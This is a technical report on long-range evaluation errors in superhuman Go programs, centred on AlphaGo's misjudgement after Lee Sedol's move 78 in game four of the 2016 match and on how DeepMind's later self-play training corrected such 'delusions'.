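# Long-range evaluation failures in superhuman Go programs

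## How does a Go program judge a game that is far from over?

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one, but its play collapsed after move 78 of game four. Later programs are much stronger but still make gross errors about how a position will end. Open-source programs that beat professionals have misread ladders, which are forced zigzag chases across the board, and some rate a large group of stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. In all these cases, the stones that matter are already on the board, and the program wrongly forecasts an outcome that is many moves ahead.

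### The Go that matters here

Stones never move, but they can be captured and removed from the board. The British Go Association's *How to Play* defines a stone's liberties as the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three on the side and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an enemy group by occupying its last liberty. A group with one liberty left is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move.

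A player may not put a stone on a point where it would have no liberty, unless the move captures something. This rule makes some groups impossible to capture. If a group encloses a single empty point, called an eye, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play in the eye, which is legal because it captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent cannot play in either one, because the stone would have no liberty and the group would still have the other eye. Players call such a group alive. Apart from a few mutual stand-offs, a group that cannot get two eyes whatever its owner does is dead, and a group whose status depends on who plays there first is unsettled.

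The game ends when both players pass. The British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules* define territory as the empty intersections that live stones of a single colour entirely surround. Go programs mostly use an equivalent count, in which each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White moves second and receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points, with the half point ruling out a draw.

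Good players seldom capture a dead group, since a move spent on it gains nothing, and they often leave an unsettled fight alone for a long time. For example, White might surround a black group of thirty stones with one eye at move 70. If the surrounding white stones also lack a second eye, the two sides are in a capturing race, and whoever fills the other's liberties first wins. If each side has four liberties, the player to move wins, but a side with five liberties against four wins whoever starts. A single stone that adds a liberty can therefore reverse the result, even if it was played for another purpose. The players don't have to finish the race at once, and the thirty stones may come off the board at move 170 or never. The outcome makes a difference of about sixty points, since one player loses thirty and the other gains them. Capturing is also slow. A group with twelve liberties takes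 twelve enemy moves to remove, or 23 moves in all if its owner keeps playing elsewhere.

So a forecast at move 70 has to get right something that becomes visible only a hundred moves later.

### Policy, value and search

No computer can try every continuation of a game that is far from over. The first stone can go in any of 361 places and the second in any of 360, so there are 129,960 ways to play the first two moves. Go programs instead combine a learned estimate of the result with a search through a small selection of continuations.

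AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), used two kinds of neural network. (A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training.) The policy network gives each legal move a probability before any search, and this probability is called the move's prior. The value network estimates from the board alone who will win. AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), has a single network that produces both outputs. Its input is a stack of 17 grids: eight show the stones of the player to move in the present position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one gives the colour to move. Its output is 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for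 passing, and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). A v of 0.6 corresponds to a win-rate estimate of 80%.

Monte Carlo tree search then improves on these raw outputs. It grows a tree of possible continuations, with the present position at the root, by repeating one cycle called a simulation. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every position s the move a with the highest total of

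Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value, for the player making the move, of all the positions the search has evaluated below move a. P(s,a) is the prior. N(s,a) is the move's visits, the number of simulations that have gone through it, and N(s) is the total visits of all moves from s. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves with a high average value. The second is a bonus proportional to the prior. It shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as the search visits the alternatives.

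When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it once, and stores the priors for the next moves. It then carries v back up the path to the root, adding one visit to each move and updating each average. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Its win-rate estimate after search is the average at the root, which can differ considerably from the value network's initial estimate.

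The prior determines which moves the search examines at all. With c = 1.1, the figure Wu (2020) gives for his program KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, assume that an untried move starts at Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, and that the favourite move has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.2. Ignoring all other moves, a rival with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 500 simulations, and a rival with a prior of 0.001 gets its first after about 35,000. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds.

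Q is also an average, so it drops slowly when the search finds a refutation. Suppose a move has 100 visits and an average value of 0.5, and the search then finds a refutation worth −1. It has to run 50 more simulations through that reply before the average falls to zero.

Silver and his co-workers measured how much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength comes from its network and how much from its search. They used the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins 75% of games. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move without looking ahead, rated 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A single pass through the network is thus enough to play at a professional level, and the search adds over 2,000 points.

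### What the value network learns to predict

AlphaGo Zero learns from games it plays against itself. At each position s, the program runs a search and records move probabilities π, which are calculated from the search's visit counts. Once the game is over, it also records the result z, which is +1 if the player to move at s won and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its policy output closer to π and to reduce (z − v)², the squared difference between the result and the network's estimate v. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

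Unlike rewards in many other learning problems, the result z is not discounted for being far off, so positions at move 10 and move 250 of the same game get the same label. The label is a noisier training signal for early positions, because many later mistakes by either side can decide the game, and each game has only one result however many positions it contains. Wu tried to get more out of each game by having KataGo's network also predict the final score and the final owner of every point on the board. He reasoned that after a loss caused by misjudging one region, a win-or-loss label doesn't identify the region at fault, while an ownership label does. When he removed these extra targets from a training run of about two days, the program's rating dropped from 1,329 to 1,139.

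The squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average result, so if the program goes on to win 80 of 100 games from positions of a certain kind, the best v for them is 0.6. This means v estimates how often the program wins from a position when it plays both sides with its own tendencies and search budget, whereas under perfect play every position is simply won or lost. In KataGo's main run, three quarters of the moves in training games came from quick searches of 100 to 200 simulations. If a group is dead but the program does not find the killing sequence, the group survives in self-play, because the same program plays both attacker and defender. The labels then record wins for the group's owner, and the value network learns that such groups are safe. That is a correct forecast of self-play, but it can fail against an opponent who knows the killing sequence.

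Resignation adds another feedback loop. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigns a training game when the search value falls below a threshold, so the program's own evaluation decides the result and the ending is never played. To guard against wrong resignations, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of games and set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. This check is sensible, but the program is again playing against itself in those games.

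### AlphaGo and its successors

The AlphaGo of 2016 learned to make its forecasts differently. Its developers trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it through self-play. In the version that beat Fan Hui, a separate value network learned from the results of games that the policy network played without search. The version that played Lee Sedol had larger networks, of 12 layers each, and its value network learned from fast games played by the complete program, including search.

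AlphaGo also had a second source of evaluation. From a new position in the tree, a fast and much weaker policy played a random game to the end, called a random playout, and the search combined the outcome with the value network's estimate. (Wu and others also use "playout" differently, to mean what this report calls a simulation.) Unlike the value network, a random playout reaches the end of the game, but its moves are poor, so it often gives the wrong result for a fight that requires one exact sequence.

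AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the playouts. It started from random weights and knew only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's specialised processors to its opponent's 48. Three programs with public code follow its design: Facebook's ELF OpenGo; Leela Zero, which trained for years on volunteers' computers; and KataGo. Wu kept the self-play loop and added some knowledge of Go to KataGo's input, including marks on stones with one, two or three liberties and on stones that a ladder captures. He estimates that KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the computation.

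### The horizon effect

Game programs misjudged events beyond the reach of their search long before they used neural networks. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called this problem in chess the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traced it to an interaction between the rule that ends the search and the formula that evaluates the last position. Chess programs of that time looked about five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and then applied a fixed formula that added up pieces and a few positional features. The program could not take into account anything the formula failed to detect in that last position.

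Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, worked through an example with a three-move search. A black pawn threatens to trap White's bishop, which cannot be saved. The program finds that if it first offers a pawn, Black has to respond, the trapping move falls outside the three moves, and the formula counts the bishop as saved. A move later the threat is back, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clearly winning position into a hopeless one. He called this the negative form of the horizon effect. In the positive form, a program takes a gain at once because it falls within the horizon, when waiting would bring more. In one of his positions, the program pushes a pawn and gets a knight for it, although a slower manoeuvre forces the pawn through to become a queen.

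Berliner wrote that the horizon effect cannot be dealt with "by merely shifting the horizon", meaning by searching further. Programmers of the day extended the most promising line by two moves to see whether a threat had really gone away. Berliner objected that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, because a threat that takes longer still lies beyond the end of the search.

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, and the value network, unlike the old formula, learns from the ends of games, so in principle its estimate already accounts for events that the tree never reaches, such as a capture sixty moves away. A Go program suffers from the horizon effect only when the search stops short of the decisive event and the network's estimate at that point is also wrong.

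### Three limits on foresight

Search depth depends mostly on how strongly the policy network favours one move. Wu points out that when moves have equal values, the selection rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to their priors. If each player has one move with a prior of 0.9 at every turn, 1,600 simulations thin out to a single one only after about 70 moves. If the best move has a prior of 0.5 each time, this happens after ten or eleven. The search can therefore follow a forced sequence that the policy network recognises across the whole board, while in a quiet position it is shallow and wide. One unlikely move in an otherwise forced line can cut the search off. More simulations let the search go deeper, but slowly where a prior is very small.

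A single pass through the network is also limited, because it performs a fixed number of operations however hard the position is. AlphaGo Zero's network has a main trunk of 39 layers, or 79 in the larger version, and each layer computes new numbers for every point from the 3-by-3 patch around it, so information moves one point per layer. That leaves plenty of layers for crossing the board in a straight line, which takes 18 steps. It leaves less room for calculations that must be done in order, such as following a winding group of fifty stones to find out whether a liberty at one end helps the other. The network may find shortcuts, and the final layers that produce v combine information from the whole board, but only after the trunk has finished. Wu added global pooling to KataGo, which at several places in the network feeds averages and maxima over the entire board back to every point, because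 convolution (the patch-by-patch computation) has a limited "perceptual radius". Without it, in the same kind of two-day comparison, the rating was 1,153 instead of 1,329. That difference measures general strength, and global pooling has uses other than long calculations, so we can infer little from it about how many of KataGo's errors came from lack of reach.

The network's judgment also depends on which positions self-play has produced. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in its shorter run and 29 million in its longer one, but the same program's move choices shaped all of them. To vary the games, the program chose its first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visits, and random noise made up a quarter of each prior at the root at every move. After move 30, however, it always played the most visited move, so a strange move whose prior the noise had raised still needed enough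 visits in the search to be played. Training also used only the latest 500,000 games, so a type of position that the program stopped playing eventually dropped out of the training data. A shape that neither side gains from building in self-play, such as a cyclic group (a connected group that forms a closed loop around other stones), may hardly appear. If an opponent builds one, the network still outputs a v for the position. A deeper trunk would not help much there, since nothing in training would have taught the extra layers what to compute.

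## What happened after Lee Sedol's move 78?

AlphaGo had already won the match by taking the first three games when game four began in Seoul on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence at the top and in the centre, which he planned to invade late. Go players call this strategy *amashi*. According to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, the American professional Michael Redmond, who commentated on the match in English, thought Lee had been trying this strategy without success since game two.

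Lee entered Black's area at the top with moves 40 to 48. AlphaGo let him cut off four of its stones on the right while it hemmed in his invading stones. Lee then probed with moves 72 to 76, and AlphaGo answered them without a mistake. By then many commentators thought he was losing again.

### From the wedge to the resignation

The diagram shows the centre and right of the board just after move 78. Letters name the columns, skipping I, and numbers name the rows. X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and W is the white stone Lee just played at L11. Points a (K10) and b (L10) are two of Black's possible answers.

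```
     G H J K L M N O P Q R S
14   X . . . . X O O . . . .
13   X . . O . . X O . . . .
12   O . . . . X X O . . . .
11   . . . X W X O X O O O .
10   . X . a b . O X X X O .
 9   . . O . X . O . . . . .
 8   . . . . . . . . . . . .
```

Black's stones at K11 and M11, together with H10 and L9, formed a loose wall between White's invading stone at K13 and another white stone at J9. Lee put a stone into a one-point gap in the wall, a move called a wedge. The stone had only two liberties, L12 above it and L10 below it, so Black could put it in atari from either side. Instead, AlphaGo played K10 at move 79, which supported K11 from below.

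Lee played M10. AlphaGo put the wedging stone in atari with L12, and Lee left it in atari and played K12 (move 82), which pressed on K11 from above. AlphaGo then tried to shut in the three white stones at N9, N10 and N11 with N8 and P8 (moves 83 and 85), which commentators thought reasonable. But Lee's replies at O9 and P9 left the four black stones he had cut off earlier, at O11, O10, P10 and Q10, with only one liberty, at Q9.

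Black's play then collapsed. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that rely on Monte Carlo search. Four of AlphaGo's eight moves in that stretch, at Q9, R9, S9 and T9, extended the four stones in atari to the edge of the board without making them safe, and Lee captured all eight stones at move 176. Another, L10, captured the wedging stone, but by then that helped little. Lee replied at J11 and later at J10, which gave him a column of stones down to J9, through Black's wall.

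Lee was ahead by move 92. An Younggil, a professional Go player who analysed the game, called Black's move 105, at L7, the final losing move. AlphaGo found good tactics between moves 131 and 141 but never caught up, and it resigned after Lee's move 180. By then Lee had used up his two hours and two of his three one-minute overtime periods.

### What the value network's estimate did

During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had "got confused on move 87", as 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports. He then corrected himself, writing that the mistake was move 79 and that the program's evaluation had reflected it only at around move 87. NPR (2016) quotes a further message, in which Hassabis explained that he was referring to the output of the value network: "It was around 70% at move 79 and then dived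 on move 87."

Hassabis gave only these two points on the curve, and he did not say whether the 70% was for the position before or after AlphaGo's reply at K10. The analysis of the wedge below suggests that 70% for Black may have been quite accurate before K10. After K10 it was too high, and the network's estimate apparently stayed high while both sides played several more moves in the area where the trouble was.

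He did not say how far the estimate fell either, but the resignation rule gives a clue. According to accounts of the match, AlphaGo resigned once it estimated its chance of winning at less than 20%, a threshold chosen to be similar to the point where professionals resign. AlphaGo made 47 moves from move 87 to the end, 37 of them after the move that An thought had lost the game. If the rule worked as described, the estimate it used, which may have been the one after search, stayed at 20% or above for nearly all of those moves. The drop at move 87 therefore probably brought AlphaGo's evaluation closer to the professionals' view, but not all the way to it.

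In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on the match, written by Fan Hui with the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The commentaries include assessments AlphaGo made during the games, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016).

### The 1-in-10,000 figure

Many accounts of game four say that AlphaGo gave move 78 a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. The best source for the number is a post that Google, DeepMind's parent company, published just after the match. The post gives AlphaGo's move 37 in game two a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", and gives Lee's move 78 the same chance of being played. Google DeepMind repeats both figures on its page about AlphaGo. Go players got the stronger wording, "less than 1 in 10,000", from a forum user's recollection of an interview with Hassabis.

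The two figures match, but they describe moves by different players. AlphaGo played move 37, and the figure means that human experts would hardly ever have played there, although AlphaGo's search preferred it. Move 78 was Lee's, and the figure means that AlphaGo's model of good play gave it a very low probability.

Google's post doesn't specify which part of the program produced the number. The most likely source is the policy network, which was first trained on human games. If so, the figure is the prior for L11, and a prior that small would have kept the wedge out of AlphaGo's search almost entirely. By the previous section's calculation, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 3.3 million simulations. That calculation uses KataGo's constant rather than AlphaGo's, so only the rough size of the number applies to AlphaGo. The estimate is consistent with a March 2018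 experiment in which an amateur ran an early, small Leela Zero network on the position before move 78 for about five million simulations, and it never examined L11.

A tiny prior for the wedge explains why AlphaGo did not predict the move, but it does not by itself explain the bad reply, because the search for move 79 started from a position that already contained the stone. AlphaGo also spent its usual minute or so on move 79, and longer on move 87, according to a chart of move times in a later part of a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19 (Solomon, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*; the chart was posted by another contributor).

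### Was the wedge sound?

Nearly everyone praised move 78 on the day. Gu Li called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes Redmond as saying that it was "really brilliant" and enabled Lee to win. Garlock reports that a day later, after going over the game carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", although it had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. Redmond discussed the key points with members of the DeepMind team after the game and at breakfast the next morning, and they were still trying to understand what had gone wrong.

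Most analysts settled on L10, the atari from below, as the refutation. Professionals' opinions on it come mostly second-hand, through the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, started by apetresc (2016). In the main line there, which is An Younggil's, Black plays L10 and White leaves the wedging stone in atari to play J11, on the far side of K11. After Black J10, White G11, Black F10 and White K12, Black plays G10, which An considered the critical move because it guards against a cut at H14. White can then capture the black stone at K11 by playing K10, but Black answers at K9 and keeps White's gains small.

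Kim Myungwan, a top-ranked professional commentating for the American Go Association, also concluded during the broadcast that the same line was not good enough for White. The Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue searched for an answer to L10 in his video review of the game and found none. Cho Hyeyeon, another top-ranked professional, wrote that the wedge didn't work even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

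Some disagreed. According to one analysis that a forum member passed on, White had a better line against L10, taking about ten points off Black's area at the top and gaining about fifteen on the right. White's game would then be somewhat difficult but close enough to play on. Another member thought he had found a way for White to break out, but withdrew the claim after watching Zhang's video. There was also a rumour that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then two of the strongest players in the world, had found variations that favoured Lee, but Solomon went back to both men's broadcasts and found that neither had looked at L10. The case against the wedge therefore rests on several professionals who examined the best reply, while the most confident praise came from people who had not considered it. L10 was not obvious even to the professionals who examined it, and An said he had missed it while watching the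 game live.

Later programs support the professionals' verdict. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a website that analyses Go games with KataGo, says that KataGo would "keep a comfortable lead" after move 78. The review gives no win-rate estimate or variations, so it is weak evidence, but KataGo is far stronger than anyone who judged the position in 2016. DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. According to wineandgolover's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, said in a talk in Leiden in June 2016 that move 79 was a blunder in a favourable game and that the then-current AlphaGo answered the wedge correctly.

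Move 78 was still a reasonable choice for Lee, because a player who is behind has to complicate the game, and a move that loses to one precise reply can still be the best practical chance. Lee said something close to this at the press conference. In the forum's translation, he had expected to get a result in the centre more easily, feared he was about to lose again, and could find no other move however hard he looked, so the praise puzzled him. According to DW, he also said that day that he had found two weaknesses in AlphaGo, which had more trouble playing Black and responded badly to an unexpected move.

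Ten years later Lee put more weight on the second point. In a talk at Seoul National University on 5 March 2026, covered by Seoul Shinmun in *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”* (김, 2026), he said that he would never have played the move against a human. He said he played it only to cause a bug in AlphaGo, and that it was the first and last time he had knowingly gone against his own principles. (The report prints "move 68", evidently a slip for 78.) The two accounts differ in emphasis, and the 2016 one is much closer to the event. They are compatible if Lee could find nothing that worked and picked the move that seemed hardest for the program to handle. He has never claimed that the wedge was correct against the best defence.

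If L10 refutes the wedge, Black was still ahead after move 78, and an evaluation that favoured Black was right. In that case, the failure began when Black played K10 instead of L10, and it continued while the estimate stayed high.

It is less clear that K10 alone lost the game. An put the losing move at 105, AlphaGo's thirteenth move in the bad stretch that began at 81, and Lee took the lead only around move 92. In the 2018 experiment, Leela Zero also answered the wedge at K10, and it followed AlphaGo's moves until move 83, where it chose L14 instead of N8. When its user let it play both sides from there, with about two million simulations per move, Black won. One game between two copies of a weak early network is little evidence about the position, and both copies may have missed White's best moves. But the result leaves open the possibility that AlphaGo still had a playable game after its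 first mistake and lost it with the moves it made once its estimate had fallen.

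## Why did AlphaGo misjudge the position, and how was it repaired?

AlphaGo gave Lee's wedge at move 78 a tiny prior probability, so it had analysed the move almost not at all. That does not explain the two errors that followed. AlphaGo answered at K10 rather than L10, and its value network continued to favour Black until about move 87.

### How a small prior starves a move

If all of White's moves look equally good to the search, only the exploration bonus separates them, and it is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's prior and N its visits so far. Suppose that White's most likely move has a prior of 0.5 and the wedge has a prior of 0.0001. The search first tries the wedge when the favourite's bonus has dropped to the same level:

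0.5 / (1 + N) = 0.0001 / 1

This gives N = 4,999, so the favourite gets about 5,000 visits before the wedge gets one. White's other moves also get visits in proportion to their priors, so by that point White's moves have had nearly 10,000 visits in total. These numbers illustrate the rule and are not AlphaGo's settings in the match.

Assuming that all moves look equally good gives the wedge more visits than it would otherwise get. Without that assumption, AlphaGo first visits the wedge only after about 3.3 million simulations, as calculated in the previous section. DeepMind gave AlphaGo's speed as about 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute. If each simulation evaluates one new position, a minute's search would have visited the wedge a few hundred times with the assumption and about once without it. Either way, AlphaGo had almost nothing stored about what might follow.

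AlphaGo's search for move 79 may have been weaker because it had not expected Lee's move 78. When the opponent plays a move that the search expected, the program keeps the part of the tree below it and starts with some analysis already done. In the forum discussion that apetresc started, one player suggested that AlphaGo's reading was much weaker than normal at move 79 because it lacked this earlier analysis. A rough calculation suggests the handicap was modest. If AlphaGo searched for a minute during Lee's turn and spent half its visits on the move it expected, that move would have brought 1.8 million visits, on top of the 3.6 million that AlphaGo could run in its own minute. After an unexpected move, it would then have a third fewer visits than usual. Another player doubted that more thinking would have helped, since the evaluation did not drop until move 87.

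### A starved line or a wrong evaluation

Before DeepMind had analysed the game, David Ormerod of Go Game Guru suspected that AlphaGo's search was at fault. He argued that programs using Monte Carlo tree search prune lines that seem irrelevant, and sometimes prune the one sequence that matters. AlphaGo's search never deletes a move, but it can have much the same effect by giving an unlikely move very few simulations.

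This can explain move 79 only if the starved move is one of White's moves after K10, since the wedge was already on the board. Suppose that 80% of 3.6 million simulations go through K10, and that White's winning continuation consists of two moves with a prior of 0.01 each, with an obvious black reply between them. If all moves look equally good, about 290 simulations reach the end of that sequence, or one in 10,000 of those that went through K10, which is too few to change its average much. But if the value network rates the resulting position as good for White, the search sends more simulations the same way, and K10's average begins to drop. The line stays starved only while the value network misjudges where it leads, so Ormerod's explanation also requires an error in that network.

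The timing also suggests that pruning alone does not explain the error. AlphaGo searched again for moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position two moves further into the line Lee was playing. A sequence too deep to find at move 79 should have been easier to find six moves later. Pruning also cannot explain the 70% win estimate that Hassabis reported, because the value network produced that figure without search.

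The value network may have misjudged the position because its training games contained too few like it, leaving the network to extrapolate from others. Alternatively, the training games may have contained plenty of similar positions, but with misleading results. If the copy of AlphaGo that played White usually missed the right continuation, an estimate of 70% for Black could be correct for self-play but still a poor forecast against Lee, who found it.

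An error of this kind reinforces itself, because the same estimates guide the search in the next round of training games. The search rarely steers White into a line that the network rates as good for Black, so the games that would correct the network seldom occur. This explanation fits the training method and the long period in which AlphaGo overrated its position, but the evidence for it is indirect. Testing it would require finding similar positions in the training games and counting how many each side won.

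### What DeepMind has said about the cause

The most direct public statement by a member of the AlphaGo team is a slide from Aja Huang's talk in Leiden on 29 June 2016 (dated by Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks*, 2016). According to a viewer's notes on the recording, the slide listed two possible explanations, each with a question mark. The first was the horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the search tree, and the second was a weakness in the value network, caused by too few similar positions in the training set.

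DeepMind seems never to have published a fuller technical diagnosis. Such a diagnosis would give the priors, visits and value estimates for moves 78 to 87, and show the effect of changing one part of the program while keeping the rest the same. The team's remarks contain little of this beyond Hassabis's two readings and the 1-in-10,000 figure. Fan had access to AlphaGo's data for *Game 5*, part of DeepMind's published commentaries. He mentions there that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4", without explaining the confusion.

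Researchers outside DeepMind had less information. Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, tried to predict the program's weaknesses from its published design and public games. It is reasonable to conclude that the value network misjudged the position and the search failed to correct it, but nobody outside DeepMind can say how much each contributed to the error.

### Threats that work only if White ignores them

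Moves 87 to 101 were a different kind of mistake, because AlphaGo's estimate had fallen by then. *Wishful Thinking*, an article by Kierulf on the website of the Go program SmartGo, attributes them to the way the search averages its results. Its examples are moves 87 and 161, threats that White could easily refute and that cost Black points or future chances. The search finds the refutation, but it also spends some visits on positions where White plays elsewhere and the threat succeeds. Including those results in the average makes the threat look better than it is.

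For example, suppose Black has a 20% chance of winning after a quiet move. A threat leaves him with 18% if White answers it and 90% if White ignores it. White will answer it, so the threat is the worse move. But if 5% of the visits go to positions where White ignores the threat, its average is 21.6%, and the search ranks it above the quiet move. The two moves tie when that share is 2.8%. If Black is instead ahead, with 70% after the quiet move, 68% after an answered threat and 95% after an ignored one, they tie at 7.4%, because a player who is already winning has less to gain from an opponent's blunder.

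This does not fully explain AlphaGo's play by itself, because visits to a bad reply grow only with the square root of the total. After several thousand visits to a threat, White normally ignores it in only a fraction of one per cent of them, too few to offset a loss of two percentage points. But the loss may have looked much smaller to AlphaGo. It maximised its chance of winning and took no account of the margin, so giving up a few points in a game it was already losing hardly changed its estimate. If a useless exchange lowers that estimate by a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even share in the example falls to 0.14%. AlphaGo's random playouts had a similar flaw, because the weak policy that played them sometimes left threats unanswered.

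Another possible cause is the negative horizon effect that Berliner described in chess. Each threat and its answer add two moves to the line being searched, which may push a bad outcome beyond the depth that the search reaches.

A losing program has good reason to take risks, but a gamble is useful only if the opponent will find it hard to answer. AlphaGo extended four doomed stones along the ninth line, which Lee could answer easily.

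Kierulf considered two repairs. One was to shift the komi internally, as SmartGo does, until the program has a good chance of winning, so that it plays sensible moves and loses narrowly unless the opponent makes a mistake. He doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, whose value network learned to predict only who wins. The other repair was to treat the answer to a threat as a yes-or-no question and value the threat by White's best reply instead of an average over all replies.

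### Delusions

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, had expected something like game four. In *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the team had found before the match that AlphaGo developed a "delusion" in about one game in five. He described a delusion as a hole in the program's knowledge that kept it from fully understanding a position for tens of moves. He said AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human except when it had a delusion, when the opposite was true.

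Just before the match, everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. The predictions varied widely, and Silver held up four, based on the data. His prediction of 4–1 is the most likely score if a delusion occurs independently in one game in five and always makes AlphaGo lose, and AlphaGo wins every other game. Under these assumptions, the probability is 41% for 4–1, 33% for 5–0, and about 6% for Lee winning the match.

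The team knew roughly how often delusions occurred, but on the day of game four the Korean site beSUCCESS quoted Silver as saying that it was hard to tell when and where such holes would occur, and that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". The available opponents were too weak or too similar. According to Silver (2016), the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, so if that version had delusions, those programs hardly ever exploited them. The match version could give this earlier AlphaGo a handicap of three to four stones and still beat it more than half the time, but two versions of one program can misjudge the same positions, and games between them may never expose the error.

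In game five, AlphaGo, playing White this time, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let Lee kill a white group on the left side. As Fan describes it, the choice was foolish by human standards, but AlphaGo's win rate barely changed. It had been 56% at move 26 and was above 70% by move 68. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team was convinced AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that it had been right to expect a win. The dead stones had kept some value because they made a later white move at the bottom possible. Delusions were hard to recognise because AlphaGo's confident, strange play looked much the same from outside in both games, although its evaluation was wrong in game four and apparently right in game five.

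### Repair through more self-play

Silver told Communications of the ACM, for *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, that the team "tried many different things", which he did not list, and that in the end the repair came down to trusting trial-and-error learning to correct its own errors. Huang's audience in Leiden also got the impression that the fix had mostly been more training. At the May 2017 summit in Wuzhen, where AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, Hassabis called the problem a knowledge gap. According to The Verge, he said the team had worked to teach AlphaGo how to handle such positions, or to have it learn by itself. He was confident that it now played them better, but said the team could not be sure until it had faced a master like Ke.

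In the podcast, Silver traced AlphaGo's errors to the human games it started from, the search, and the learning algorithm itself. He did not think a designer could remove such errors one at a time in a complex system, so he argued for more reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from wins and losses), which would let the system find and correct them itself. When a program plays on from a position that it wrongly rates as won, it loses, and the program learns from the result to give the position a lower value. For example, if a network gives Black a 70% chance of winning, its value estimate v is 0.4 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The squared error is 0.36 if Black wins and 1.96 if Black loses, so a loss lowers the estimate more than a win raises it.

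This works only if White wins some of those games, so the copy playing White has to find the refutation sometimes, by search or by luck. AlphaGo Zero's random noise and randomly chosen early moves make lucky finds more frequent. Each improved network plays the next batch of games, so a refutation found once can become part of normal play and produce more losses for Black to learn from.

The team also tested AlphaZero, the later version that learned chess and Japanese chess as well as Go, on 100 positions it had collected that had caused delusions in AlphaGo. AlphaZero judged all of them correctly. Silver told Communications of the ACM that the number of corrected positions rose as training went on. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

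Testing the program on these positions gives better evidence of repair than winning games, because it checks for the errors directly. But the team could include only positions whose errors it had already noticed, so a perfect score does not show how many other errors remained. Training corrected the errors in a fixed order, which suggests that some positions are harder than others to learn by this method, whatever weights the program starts from. If so, errors late in the order could survive in every copy that stops training at about the same point, and comparing copies would not reveal them.

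### What the 100–0 result proves

Silver gave self-play alone about a fifty-fifty chance of reaching the level of the AlphaGo version that had played Lee. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 100 games to 0.

The result rules out frequent game-losing delusions against that opponent. If AlphaGo Zero lost one game in five to delusions, its chance of winning 100 in a row would be about one in five billion. At a loss rate of 3%, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of winning all 100, so rare delusions could remain. AlphaGo's 60–0 record against strong professionals in online games at the turn of 2017 is similar evidence, and those opponents weren't copies of the program. But most of those games were fast, which left the humans little time to look for weaknesses.

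The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about errors that the old version could not provoke, because a program that is much stronger in the positions that arise between the two can win every game even if it badly misjudges other positions. The result also doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero differed from the old version in its search and network design as well as its training, and any of these changes could have removed some delusions.

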